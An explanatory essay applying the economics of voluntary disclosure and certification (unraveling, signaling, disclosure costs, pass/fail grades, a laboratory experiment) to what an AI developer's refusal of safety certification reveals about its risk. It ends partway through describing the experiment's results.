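# Does refusing AI safety certification signal high risk? Voluntary disclosure and the unraveling argument

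## Why silence can be read as bad news

Certification is an outside body's statement that a company or product meets a stated standard. Many schemes are voluntary, and outsiders see only who holds a certificate. Suppose such a scheme exists for AI safety, and most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are certified, but one developer that could apply doesn't. What should an observer conclude about the risk its models pose?

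In what follows, the abstainer is a developer that goes without certification, and the audience is whoever observes that choice, which might be a customer, an investor, an insurer, a regulator or a court. Economists writing between 1970 and 1981 argued that if quality is cheap to prove, every seller except the worst will prove it, so buyers should assume a silent seller is the worst. An audience could instead draw the milder conclusion that abstention carries no information, since a company may have many reasons for not applying.

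### Hidden quality and adverse selection

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so both sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so the price falls and owners of middling cars drop out next.

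In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, the average drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56. At every price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so no cars sell.

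Economists call this adverse selection. A market or scheme attracts the worse types because others cannot tell them apart from the better ones. Akerlof found the same mechanism in health insurance for people over 65. An insurer cannot simply raise the premium to match the risk, because the people who still buy are those most certain they will need the insurance.

Unlike the sellers of good used cars in Akerlof's account, a careful frontier developer may well stay in the market even if nobody can see how careful it has been. But Akerlof's point about incentives still applies. When buyers judge sellers by a group average, the return on one seller's good quality goes mainly to the group, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety but earns no more trust than a careless rival has a reason to spend less. Akerlof listed several institutions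 that counter this incentive, including guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification.

### The unraveling argument

In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) considered what happens when an above-average seller can get certified instead of leaving the market. The best seller certifies first, then the next best, and so on down. In their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) credit Viscusi with the name still used for this process, "unraveling".

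An example with five imaginary developers illustrates the argument. Their safety scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake it. The audience knows there is one developer at each score, but not which developer has which score. It therefore values any silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones. Each developer wants the audience to value it as highly as possible.

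| Developers still silent | Value the audience puts on each | Developers that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

While everyone is silent, developer 5 loses two points by not disclosing and developer 4 loses one, so both disclose. This lowers the average of the developers still silent to 2. Developer 3, which at first had nothing to gain, would now be undervalued if it stayed silent, so it discloses too. Developer 2 then discloses for the same reason. Developer 1 gains nothing by disclosing, because the audience values it correctly either way.

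The rounds are a way to find the equilibrium and need not happen one after another. An audience that can work through the table will value silence at 1 from the start, and developers that expect this will disclose from the start. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) analyzed a two-player game with scores from 1 to 5 and found this outcome to be its only equilibrium of the relevant kind. However, the people who played the game in the laboratory were less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts.

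The argument does not depend on competition between sellers. Grossman and Hart (1980) gave an early version in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended the result to a monopolist who meets his customers only once and so has the strongest motive to mislead them. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the law forbids false labels. If a box has no label, buyers can infer that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". They can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Since buyers assume the lowest quality that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

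On Grossman's argument, a developer's silence is just as suspicious when it has no rivals as when all its rivals hold the certificate. The rivals' certificates do, however, provide evidence that the certificate exists, that companies in this business can get it, and that they will pay for it.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result in a way that shows why a developer can't benefit from withholding information more cleverly. Here s is the developer's true score and r is whatever it reports, which may be nothing. Two facts hold in equilibrium.

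- A developer can always disclose s and be worth s to the audience. It will choose another report only if the audience then values it at s or more. So the audience's estimate after r is at least s, for every developer.
- The audience does not fool itself on average. Over all developers, the average of its estimates equals the average of the true scores.

If one developer were estimated above its true score, the average estimate would exceed the average score, which the second fact rules out. Every developer is therefore estimated at exactly its true score. In the example of the five, the scores add up to 15. When all are silent, the estimates also add up to 15, but developers 1 and 2 are overestimated by three points in total, and developers 4 and 5 are underestimated by the same amount. Developers 4 and 5 can correct this at no cost by disclosing their scores.

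Milgrom called the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism". He also noted another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores everything the seller reports, so the seller reports nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. He set that outcome aside as unnatural because a buyer who received precise and relevant information would probably use it.

### What the argument requires

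This conclusion depends on conditions, of which Dranove and Jin list eight. They note that the failure of any one could stop the unraveling, and that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets.

For silence to be read as bad news, the information must be verifiable, meaning that a developer can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Grossman distinguished claims any third party can check, such as the weight of a diamond, from claims nobody can check, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, where "best" has no definite meaning. "Our model is safe" is also too vague to check, but a third party could more readily verify a score on a named test or the presence of a particular safeguard. Buyers must also know what to ask for. Grossman conceded that a law requiring disclosure seems useful where quality is so vague that buyers don't know the right question,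 which may be true of AI safety.

Milgrom added the stricter requirement that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. He then considered a seller with many pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only a few. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. By this reasoning, if a developer published ten of its hundred test results, its audience would assume that the other ninety were no better than the weakest of the ten.

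The theorem also requires disclosure to be free, and Grossman himself warned that it fails otherwise. The effect of a disclosure cost is large, so the next section calculates it separately.

An audience can read silence as a sign of a bad score only if each developer knows its own score and the audience knows that it does. Otherwise, a silent developer may never have run the tests. This condition is much harder to meet in AI safety, a young field with unsettled methods of measurement, than for a seller of boxed apples.

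The unraveling argument requires every audience to want more safety and to agree on what counts as safer. Dranove and Jin assume that quality has a single dimension, and that all consumers have the same taste for it and will pay something for any improvement. If some customers prefer a model with fewer restrictions, a developer that sells mainly to them might keep quiet about a high score. If one developer is better at preventing misuse and another at preventing accidents, "the safest silent developer" has no clear meaning, and the unraveling cannot start.

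Finally, the audience must notice the silence, know roughly what scores are possible, and reason about why a developer would be silent. What "worst" means depends on the range of possible scores. If the five developers had scores of 91 to 95 on a scale of 100, unraveling would run exactly as before, and the silent developer would be the one at 91, which is the least safe of the five but still safe by the scale. Silence therefore reveals where a developer falls in the range the audience has in mind, but the unraveling argument doesn't establish whether a developer at that point is dangerous.

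Grossman concluded from his theorem that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. He told readers to treat that conclusion "with extreme caution" in other cases.

### Signaling, and which model a certificate fits

In 1973, Michael Spence described a different way that behavior can reveal hidden quality. In his account of the job market, talented workers get an education to show employers their talent. Education works as a signal because it takes talented workers less effort than untalented ones, and it need not measure or improve their talent.

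Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that an audience pays a developer 10 more if it believes the developer is safe rather than risky. Preparing for an audit costs a safe developer 4, because its controls are already in place, and costs a risky developer 15. The safe developer applies and gains 6, while the risky one would lose 5 and stays away. Economists call this separation, meaning that the types act differently and so reveal themselves. If preparation cost 4 for both, both would want to apply, and if it cost 15 for both, neither would. In either case the types pool, meaning that they act alike, and the audience learns nothing from whether a developer applies. In general, the types separate when the reward is more than the safe type's cost but less than the risky type's.

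In the unraveling argument, a risky developer cannot imitate a safe one because the information is verifiable, while in Spence's signaling argument it could, but would not profit from doing so. Disclosure and signaling also differ in what the audience needs to know. Grossman contrasted his model with a later one of Spence's, from 1977, in which many sellers offer warranties and buyers know from the market how warranties relate to quality. Grossman's buyers don't need that experience, because they infer quality by working out which seller would have found it profitable to say so little. This makes the disclosure model attractive for an industry with few developers and short histories, though it relies more on the audience's reasoning.

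Papers on certification describe it both as disclosure of verifiable information and as signaling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler) treats certificates as verifiable information that sellers obtain from certifiers and then disclose. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) calls certification a signaling device when the seller initiates it and an inspection device when the buyer does. In *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017), sellers again use it to signal. The two descriptions are compatible because, if a certifier tests honestly, applying is worthwhile only for a seller that expects to pass. A good seller therefore gains more from applying than a bad one, even when both pay the same fee.

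A safety certificate resembles verifiable disclosure to the extent that the certifier measures something about the models and reports it truthfully. It resembles a pure signal to the extent that it records a burden the developer has taken on, such as signing a code of conduct or filing documents, that a risky developer could also take on with some effort. An audit that makes a developer repair faults before it can pass combines the two, because the result is verifiable and the repairs are a heavier burden for a developer with more faults. When a developer declines a test, the audience naturally suspects that it expected a poor result. How suspicious the audience should be of a developer that declines a burden depends on whether the burden is heavier for a risky company than for a safe one, and some paperwork is equally tedious for both.

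Most certificates also differ from the five-developer example because they give a pass rather than a score. If the pass mark is 3, developers 3, 4 and 5 can obtain the certificate, and an audience that sees nothing else values each of them at 4. Developers 1 and 2 cannot pass, so they do not apply and are valued at 1.5 each. Unraveling stops among the abstainers because developer 2 cannot show that it is better than developer 1. It may continue among the holders if they can publish their full scores. Developer 5 will publish to be valued at 5 instead of 4. The other two holders are then valued at 3.5 each, so developer 4 publishes too, and the audience infers that a holder without a published score got a 3. Milgrom similarly observed that a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much.

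### How much abstention should change an estimate

Full unraveling is an extreme case. In practice, some safe developers abstain and some risky ones obtain certificates, so the audience needs a way to judge how much evidence of risk an abstention provides. Milgrom's paper provides one by classifying news according to how its probability varies with the true quality. News is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the quality, good if it is more probable the higher the quality, and bad if it is less favorable than neutral news.

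For two types of developer, high-risk and low-risk, Bayes' theorem puts this in one line:

odds of high risk after abstention = odds before × (abstention rate of high-risk developers ÷ abstention rate of low-risk developers)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the audience starts with a 20% probability that a developer is high-risk, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that 90% of high-risk developers and 60% of low-risk ones abstain. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the odds after a developer abstains are 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. Counting gives the same result. Of 100 developers, 20 are high-risk and 18 of them abstain, while 80 are low-risk and 48 of them abstain, so 18 of the 66 abstainers are high-risk.

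If only 10% of low-risk developers abstain, the ratio rises to 9 and the probability to 69%. This change comes entirely from low-risk developers, since high-risk developers behave as before.

| High-risk developers that abstain | Low-risk developers that abstain | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
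| 90% | 0% | no limit | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 14% |

These rates are invented. The first row shows pooling, where abstention is neutral news. The fourth shows what unraveling would produce. In the last row, abstention is good news, which could happen if certificates were easy to get and most useful to risky developers.

The starting probability also matters. An audience that starts at 5% instead of 20% and applies the ratio of 9 ends at 32%, so two observers can agree on how strongly an abstention signals high risk and still disagree about how likely the abstainer is to be high-risk.

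The audience can count abstainers, but it cannot observe the separate abstention rates of high-risk and low-risk developers because it does not know which developers are high-risk. The count still limits the probability that an abstainer is high-risk, which cannot exceed the share of all developers that are high-risk divided by the share that abstain. If one developer in five is high-risk and four in five abstain, at least three of the four abstainers are low-risk, whatever their motives. The probability that any one of them is high-risk is then at most 25%, unless the audience knows something else about it. If only one in five abstains, the limit is 100%. A lone abstainer may therefore be much more likely to be high-risk than one of many, but whether it is depends on how often a low-risk developer would have declined the same certificate.

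## Why safe developers may still stay uncertified

A simple model shows what determines how many low-risk developers stay uncertified. Each developer has a safety score s, and scores are spread evenly from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). As in the five-developer example, each developer knows its own score, and the audience assigns all silent developers their average score. A developer earns the score the audience believes it has. Certification reveals the true score and costs c, and developers below some threshold, s*, stay silent. The results below describe this model and are not measurements of real AI developers.

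### The effect of cost

The threshold is the score at which a developer gains nothing by switching. If it certifies, it earns s* − c. If it stays silent, it earns the average of the silent group, whose scores run evenly from 0 to s*, so that average is s*/2. Setting the two equal gives the first result:

s* − c = s*/2, so s* = 2c

At c = 0.1 the threshold is 0.2, so the least safe fifth of developers abstain, and their average safety is 0.1. Certifying would raise the audience's estimate of a developer at 0.19 by only 0.09, which is less than the cost of 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody certifies, because even a developer with a perfect score would net at most 0.5 after the cost, and the audience assigns 0.5 to everyone when all stay silent.

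*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia on company managers added a cost of disclosing to the theory of disclosure. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) derived the quality threshold for disclosure as 2c when quality is evenly spread, where c is the cost. For other distributions, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* (Smith) gives the general condition that the threshold minus the cost must equal the average quality below the threshold.

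When disclosure is costly, traders cannot tell whether a silent firm is withholding bad news or fairly good news that did not justify the expense, as Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's results that the threshold for disclosure rises with its cost and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. By that reasoning, a certificate based on crude tests of AI models would leave more developers silent than an equally expensive one based on good tests.

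Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that a government should subsidize sales without disclosure. In the uniform model with c = 0.1, for example, four fifths of developers pay for certificates, but the audience's average estimate is 0.5 with or without them, so the industry's spending only changes which developers get credit. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers could not misrepresent quality. The calculation also leaves out the main purposes of a safety certificate, which are to help customers avoid harm and to give developers a reason to invest in safety. Asseyer and Weksler accept that information has social value when sellers can improve quality beforehand or buyers can act on the information afterward.

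Certification can also harm good producers who go without it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, modeled a market where good and bad producers initially sell together. When certification is expensive or inaccurate, only a small portion of the good producers may sell certified goods. Their move to certified goods still lowers the average quality of uncertified goods, which can drive the remaining good producers out of business.

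### What certification costs a frontier developer

In the model, c is the cost of certification as a fraction of what a developer would gain if the audience's estimate of its safety rose from the lowest score to the highest. Suppose, hypothetically, that this gain is worth $1 billion and that fees and staff time come to $20 million. Then c is 0.02, and only the least safe 4% abstain. If the audit also delays a release and the developer loses $100 million in sales, c rises to 0.12 and 24% abstain. As in this example, the auditor's fees may be a small part of the total cost.

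Staff time includes the work of engineers and lawyers who prepare documents, answer questions and help an auditor run tests. Only the extra work of proving safety belongs in c. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) make this distinction for drug manufacturers, whose certification costs come in substantial part from disclosing quality rather than learning it. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly has done the work of learning how safe they are, but it may have to repeat the tests in a form that an outsider accepts.

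Delay harms a developer most when it has a short lead over its rivals, because they may catch up during a few weeks of review. It does much less harm to a developer with no imminent release.

Certification may also expose secrets. Verrecchia had this kind of harm in mind, which Zhu describes as arising when competitors, shareholders or employees can use what a firm reveals. An AI auditor might need access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), to training methods or to a list of known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Smith adds that disclosure harms a firm more when good news about it is also good news for its competitors. Rivals may copy a cheap safeguard if a certificate shows that it works, but they gain little from learning only that one developer is unusually careful. Publishing only the conclusion of a confidential audit reduces the harm, though the developer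 must still trust the auditor.

Legal risk is harder to estimate. An audit creates a record of faults the developer knew about, which an injured party might use in court. A public certificate may also become a promise that the developer has to defend after an accident. On the other hand, courts may penalize a developer for hiding bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that when firms risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, they also disclose good news less often. If the law already pushes firms to disclose bad news, silence is more reassuring, and a firm with good news has less reason to pay to prove it.

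Smith notes that critics often fault the basic model for assuming that every firm faces the same cost. Suppose instead that half the developers can certify for free, the other half must pay 0.2, and the audience cannot tell them apart. The audience then values silence at about 0.14. Developers with no cost certify if their score is above 0.14, while those with the high cost certify only above 0.34. A developer at 0.3 may therefore stay silent while a less safe one at 0.2 holds a certificate. An audience learns most from a developer's silence when it can see that certification would have cost that developer little.

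### Audiences that overlook certificates or misread silence

So far the whole audience has noticed certificates and drawn the right conclusion from their absence. Inattention means that part of the audience does not notice whether a developer is certified. Let a be the share that does notice, and let everyone else value every developer at 0.5. A certificate now improves the developer's standing only with the share a, but it costs as much as before:

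a × (s* − s*/2) = c, so s* = 2c/a

At c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.4, twice its value with a fully attentive audience. If a is below 0.2, nobody certifies. Even people who pay attention then learn nothing from a developer's silence, because the safest developers are silent too.

The share a is best measured in money or influence. It might be high for a developer that sells mainly to a few banks with careful purchasing departments, and low for one that sells cheap subscriptions to millions of people.

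A certificate may also alert some customers to risks they had never considered. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, studied a monopolist whose product may have adverse effects that only some consumers are aware of. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the firm was to disclose. It disclosed more when it could inform aware consumers without alerting the others. Such a developer might show its audit to business customers who ask for it and publish nothing. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure could reduce demand for the whole industry.

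Naivety about silence is a different mistake. A naive customer reads a certificate correctly but treats an uncertified developer as average. Let a now be the share of the audience that reasons correctly about silence, while the share 1 − a values every silent developer at 0.5. A developer that certifies earns s − c from everyone, so the condition becomes:

s* − c = a × s*/2 + (1 − a) × 0.5, so s* = (2c + 1 − a)/(2 − a)

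At c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, developers with safety below about 0.47 stay silent. Their average safety is 0.23, but the audience as a whole values them at 0.37, so as a group they benefit from being overvalued.

Inattention and naivety respond differently to a lower price. If certification is free, inattention has no effect in the model, because a developer will take a free certificate to impress even a few people. But if half the audience is naive, the least safe third of developers stay silent even when certification is free, because silence earns them more than the truth would. Naivety alone cannot stop all certification at c = 0.1, since even if everyone were naive, developers with safety above 0.6 would certify to show that they are better than average. A subsidy for audits could therefore overcome inattention but would still leave some developers silent, so a naive audience might need an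 explicit label on uncertified products.

### Developers with no evidence to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming their firms' business. In one of his explanations, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

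Let a share u of developers have no evidence, whatever their true safety, and let disclosure be free for the rest. The silent group then consists of two kinds of developer. Those without evidence make up a share u of all developers and have an average score of 0.5. Those hiding a score below s* make up a share (1 − u) × s* and have an average of s*/2. At the threshold, a developer's true score equals the average of this mixed group:

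s* = [u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × s* × s*/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × s*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − u)s*² + 2us* − u = 0, whose positive solution is s* = √u/(1 + √u). At u = 0.25, the threshold is one third. Of 100 developers, 25 have nothing to disclose, 25 are hiding a low score and 50 disclose, so half of the silent developers are hiding nothing.

Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, the threshold is 0.09, and about nine others can withhold their evidence and pass as having none. But the threshold never rises above 0.5, so a developer that has evidence of above-average safety always discloses it. Smith shows that when scores follow a normal distribution, the share of firms that disclose does not depend on the average score. So if every developer in such a market became safer by the same amount, just as many would stay silent.

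How large u might be for AI depends on what the certificate covers. Smith suggests attributing silence to the cost of disclosure when managers clearly have the information, and to missing evidence when outsiders cannot tell whether they have it, as with clinical trial results that arrive at unknown times. A frontier developer surely knows whether it has a security team, a procedure for reporting incidents and a rule about who may approve a release. But it may have no good estimate of the probability that its newest model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and a certifier may have no accepted way to check such an estimate. Refusing to certify security arrangements is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than not giving an estimate of catastrophic risk.

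Smith points out that u can also include managers who can't credibly convey their information and managers who don't care what the market thinks. In AI, the first might be a developer whose internal tests no outside body recognizes, and the second a developer whose owner will fund it whatever customers think.

A developer may also lack evidence because it chose not to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. The uniform model can reproduce this result. Suppose developers start without knowing their scores, a test costs t, and publishing its result is free.

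- If disclosure is voluntary, a silent developer cannot prove that it never ran the test. Once the others test and publish, the audience assumes the worst of silence and values it near 0. Testing brings an average of 0.5, so it is worthwhile at any t below 0.5. Even if nobody else tests, a developer that tests can publish a score above 0.5 and hide a lower one, which is worth 0.125 on average.
- If the law requires every result to be published and everyone obeys, silence proves that the developer ran no test. The audience values it at 0.5. Testing also brings 0.5 on average, minus t, so no developer tests.

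Dranove and Jin illustrate the danger with a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all its findings. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) found in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* that stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also discouraged firms from looking for information. A law can avoid this by requiring firms to run the tests as well as publish the results. A voluntary certificate that requires a developer to hand over all its past results creates a milder incentive to avoid testing, since a developer that has run fewer tests has fewer results to explain.

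We can calculate how each obstacle affects an observer's estimate by defining the least safe tenth of developers as high-risk. Before the observer knows who has abstained, each developer has a 10% chance of being high-risk. Every high-risk developer abstains in the cases below, so the chance that an abstaining developer is high-risk depends on how many safer developers also abstain.

| Assumptions | Threshold s* | Share silent | Average safety of the silent | Probability that a silent developer is high-risk | Likelihood ratio |
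|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0.1 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.10 | 50% | 9 |
| Cost 0.1, half the audience inattentive | 0.40 | 40% | 0.20 | 25% | 3 |
| Cost 0.1, half the audience naive | 0.47 | 47% | 0.23 | 21% | 2.5 |
| No cost, a quarter of developers without evidence | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 20% | 2.3 |
| Cost 0.1, a quarter of developers without evidence | 0.44 | 58% | 0.34 | 17% | 1.9 |
| Cost 0.1, more than 80% of the audience inattentive | none certify | 100% | 0.50 | 10% | 1 |

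If a modest cost is the only obstacle to certification, staying uncertified is still strong evidence of high risk. When there is also a second obstacle, most uncertified developers are not high-risk, although they are still much less safe on average than certified developers.

### Strong developers that prefer silence

In all the cases above, the safest developers that have evidence certify first. In other models, even a very safe developer has a reason not to certify.

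In 2002, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To described one such reason, which they called countersignaling. People of middling quality try to show that they are not bad, while people of high quality may not bother because they expect other evidence to show their quality. That confidence distinguishes them from people of middling quality.

Suppose developers are risky, middling or excellent, and are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively to an audience. The audience can see each developer's safety record, which is always clean for excellent developers, clean 30% of the time for middling ones, and never clean for risky ones. A certificate costs 0.1 and shows only that the holder is at least middling. If the audience expects only middling developers to certify, it values a certified developer at 0.5, an uncertified one with a clean record at 1, and an uncertified one with a poor record at 0. A middling developer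 certifies because it nets 0.4 by doing so and would average only 0.3 uncertified. An excellent developer stays uncertified because it gets 1 that way and would net only 0.4 by certifying.

This outcome is fragile. If middling developers had clean records 60% of the time, they would do better to stay silent too. Even with the original numbers, excellent and middling developers both certify in another equilibrium, because the audience assumes an uncertified developer with a clean record is middling. Countersignaling also requires independent evidence that separates excellent developers from risky ones. A few years without a visible accident may not provide that evidence for AI, particularly if the worst accidents are rare. The argument gives little support to a new developer with no record.

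Safe developers may also stay uncertified to avoid price competition. Dranove and Jin report Simon Board's finding that two competing firms may both keep quiet about quality even when disclosure is free, because the losses from stronger price competition can outweigh the gain in reputation. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found a similar result in a model where two firms sell products that differ in quality and in some other feature, such as location. Some customers want only adequate quality and others always want more, and each customer also prefers one firm's location. If a firm reveals that its quality is high, customers may see the two products as closer substitutes. They then respond more to price, both firms cut prices, and profits fall. A firm with low quality also gains by staying quiet, since disclosure would drive some customers away.

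For two AI developers, the second feature might be which software each product works with. If certificates reassured customers that both were safe, more customers might choose on price. Whether this happens depends on how customers' tastes are distributed, and Hotz and Xiao claim only that it can. They also point to industries that fought compulsory disclosure, which would be strange if every firm but the worst wanted to disclose. In 1976, for example, American car dealers successfully lobbied to abolish federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars.

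A developer that can't serve more customers has less to gain from a better reputation. Dranove and Jin describe this effect for high-quality sellers, often non-profits, that have limited capacity or regulated prices, and mention teaching hospitals that were reluctant to embrace report cards. The same could be true of an AI developer short of computing power, at least until it can expand or raise its prices.

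A safe developer may also worry about its next model. Dranove and Jin summarize an argument by Grubb (2011) that a seller with a high score today may fear having to disclose a lower one later. Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so an audience that has seen one certificate will ask about the next.

Suppose a developer's current model has a safety score of 0.6, its next model is equally likely to score 0.6 or 0.2, and each certificate costs 0.1. The audience values a developer that has never certified at 0.45 and one that has stopped certifying at 0.1. If the developer had only one model to sell, it would certify, because it would net 0.5 instead of 0.45. Over two models, certifying the first yields 0.5 now and an expected 0.3 later, for a total of 0.8, while never certifying yields 0.9. The developer therefore stays silent about a model that is safer than the audience believes.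 The example assumes the audience's two valuations rather than deriving them, but it shows why a developer's first refusal should be interpreted differently from a decision to stop certifying.

### How pass/fail certificates change who abstains

Suppose a certificate in the uniform model shows only that a developer met the pass mark, p. The audience then values certified developers at (1 + p)/2 and abstainers at p/2, a difference of 0.5 whatever p is. If certification costs less than 0.5, every developer that can pass applies, so the pass mark alone determines who abstains.

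With a cost of 0.1 and a pass mark of 0.1, only the least safe tenth of developers abstain. Under exact scores, a fifth abstained, because developers between 0.1 and 0.2 would not pay to reveal scores that low. They will pay for a pass, because it gives them the same grade as the safest developers. With a pass mark of 0.6, 60% abstain, including a developer at 0.59 that would have published an exact score. Abstaining from an easy scheme is therefore a much stronger sign of low safety than abstaining from a demanding one.

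Harbaugh and Rasmusen asked which kind of certificate best informs the public when sellers can refuse certification. They measured the public's error as the average squared difference between true and estimated quality. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and certification costs c, exact scores give an error of 2c³/3, and the best pass/fail mark, 0.5, gives 1/48. Pass/fail is therefore more informative only when c exceeds about 0.31. A mixed scheme is more informative than either. It fails developers below c, gives those between c and 2c a pass without a score, and publishes exact scores above 2c. Compared with exact scores, it reduces the error by three quarters, to c³/6, and at c = 0.1 it reduces the share of developers who abstain from 20% to 10%.

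They also proved that exact scores are never the most informative scheme when certification is costly, however quality is distributed among sellers. If most sellers are good, exact scoring may attract no applicants. In one example, where the number of sellers rises steadily with quality, nobody applies for an exact score if it costs more than one third, but a pass/fail certificate still works at costs up to two thirds.

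Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels they found did. They conceded that governments may be more likely to require a label where quality is easy to measure, so the comparison does not prove that voluntary schemes use coarse grades to attract applicants.

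When a certification scheme has several grades, the value of a grade may depend on the developer's reputation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen use the example of LEED, an American system that rates the environmental impact of buildings from "Certified" up to "Platinum". A firm with a poor reputation may gladly pay for a "Silver" rating, while a firm with a good one may gain nothing from it. If an AI scheme worked the same way, a well-regarded developer that expected a middling grade might stay uncertified, even though its models were safer than those of some certified rivals.

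These results assume that the certifier wants to inform the public. In Asseyer and Weksler's 2024 model, the certifier wants profit, and sellers do not know their own quality until they pay for a test. The certifier does best by offering a precise test at a high fee, which only some sellers buy. Some sellers without a certificate therefore never took the test, while others are hiding a bad result, as in Dye's model. A regulator that wanted the market to be better informed would choose a less precise test, which would lead the certifier to charge less and more sellers to take part. Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which uses around 20 grades, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. This is consistent with their theory, though bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

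In *Test Design*, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and a public planner could improve the market's information by raising the standard. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard than sellers would, but it tests fewer sellers to maximize its revenue. A developer's absence from a monopoly certifier's scheme would be weaker evidence of risk than absence from one that almost every competent developer could afford and pass.

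## A laboratory test of what people infer from silence

Jin and colleagues studied how people interpret silence in a laboratory game where disclosure is free, every sender has the evidence, nobody can lie, and all the players know this. The study appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in its final form in 2021.

### The game

The main sessions took place at Harvard Business School with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates. Each person played 45 rounds, for a total of 7,290 pairings. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver, anonymously and at random, and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender saw the number and chose either "report" or "skip". If the sender reported, the receiver saw the true number. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw no message, and the instructions made clear that this meant the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver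 then guessed the number to the nearest half.

Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true number. An exact guess earned 110 units, a guess off by one earned 90, and a guess off by two earned 57. Senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed, whatever the true number was. A guess of 5 gave the sender 110 units, a guess of 3 gave 57, and a guess of 1 cost the sender 29. Participants earned $26.60 on average, including $5 for showing up.

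The theory predicts full unraveling, in which senders report every number above 1 and receivers who see no message guess 1. A sender who draws a 1 earns the same whether or not they report it.

### Senders' choices and receivers' guesses

Senders reported over 90% of 4s and 5s and over 80% of 3s, much as the theory predicts. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s, although the theory predicts 100%. They reported 11.0% of 1s, which is consistent with the theory, as any rate would be.

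Senders stayed silent in 2,573 rounds. The secret number was 1 in 51% of those rounds, 2 in 32%, and 3 or more in 17%. Senders with a 1 stayed silent 89% of the time and all other senders 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a 1 was about 4. In this game, silence was strong evidence of a low number, but a silent sender's number was almost as likely to be above 1 as to be 1.

Participants played under one of three sets of rules. Some kept the same role throughout and got no feedback on the outcome of each round. Others also got no feedback but switched at random between sender and receiver. A third group switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after every round. Jin and colleagues also ran sessions with 212 people at New York University, and tested a version with numbers from 1 to 10 on 84 people at Harvard. In both, participants switched roles and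 got no feedback.

A receiver who gets no message and has no other clue would naturally guess the average of all the numbers, which is 3 (or 5.5 in the ten-number game). The last column of the table shows how far receivers moved from that guess toward the true average of the unreported numbers.

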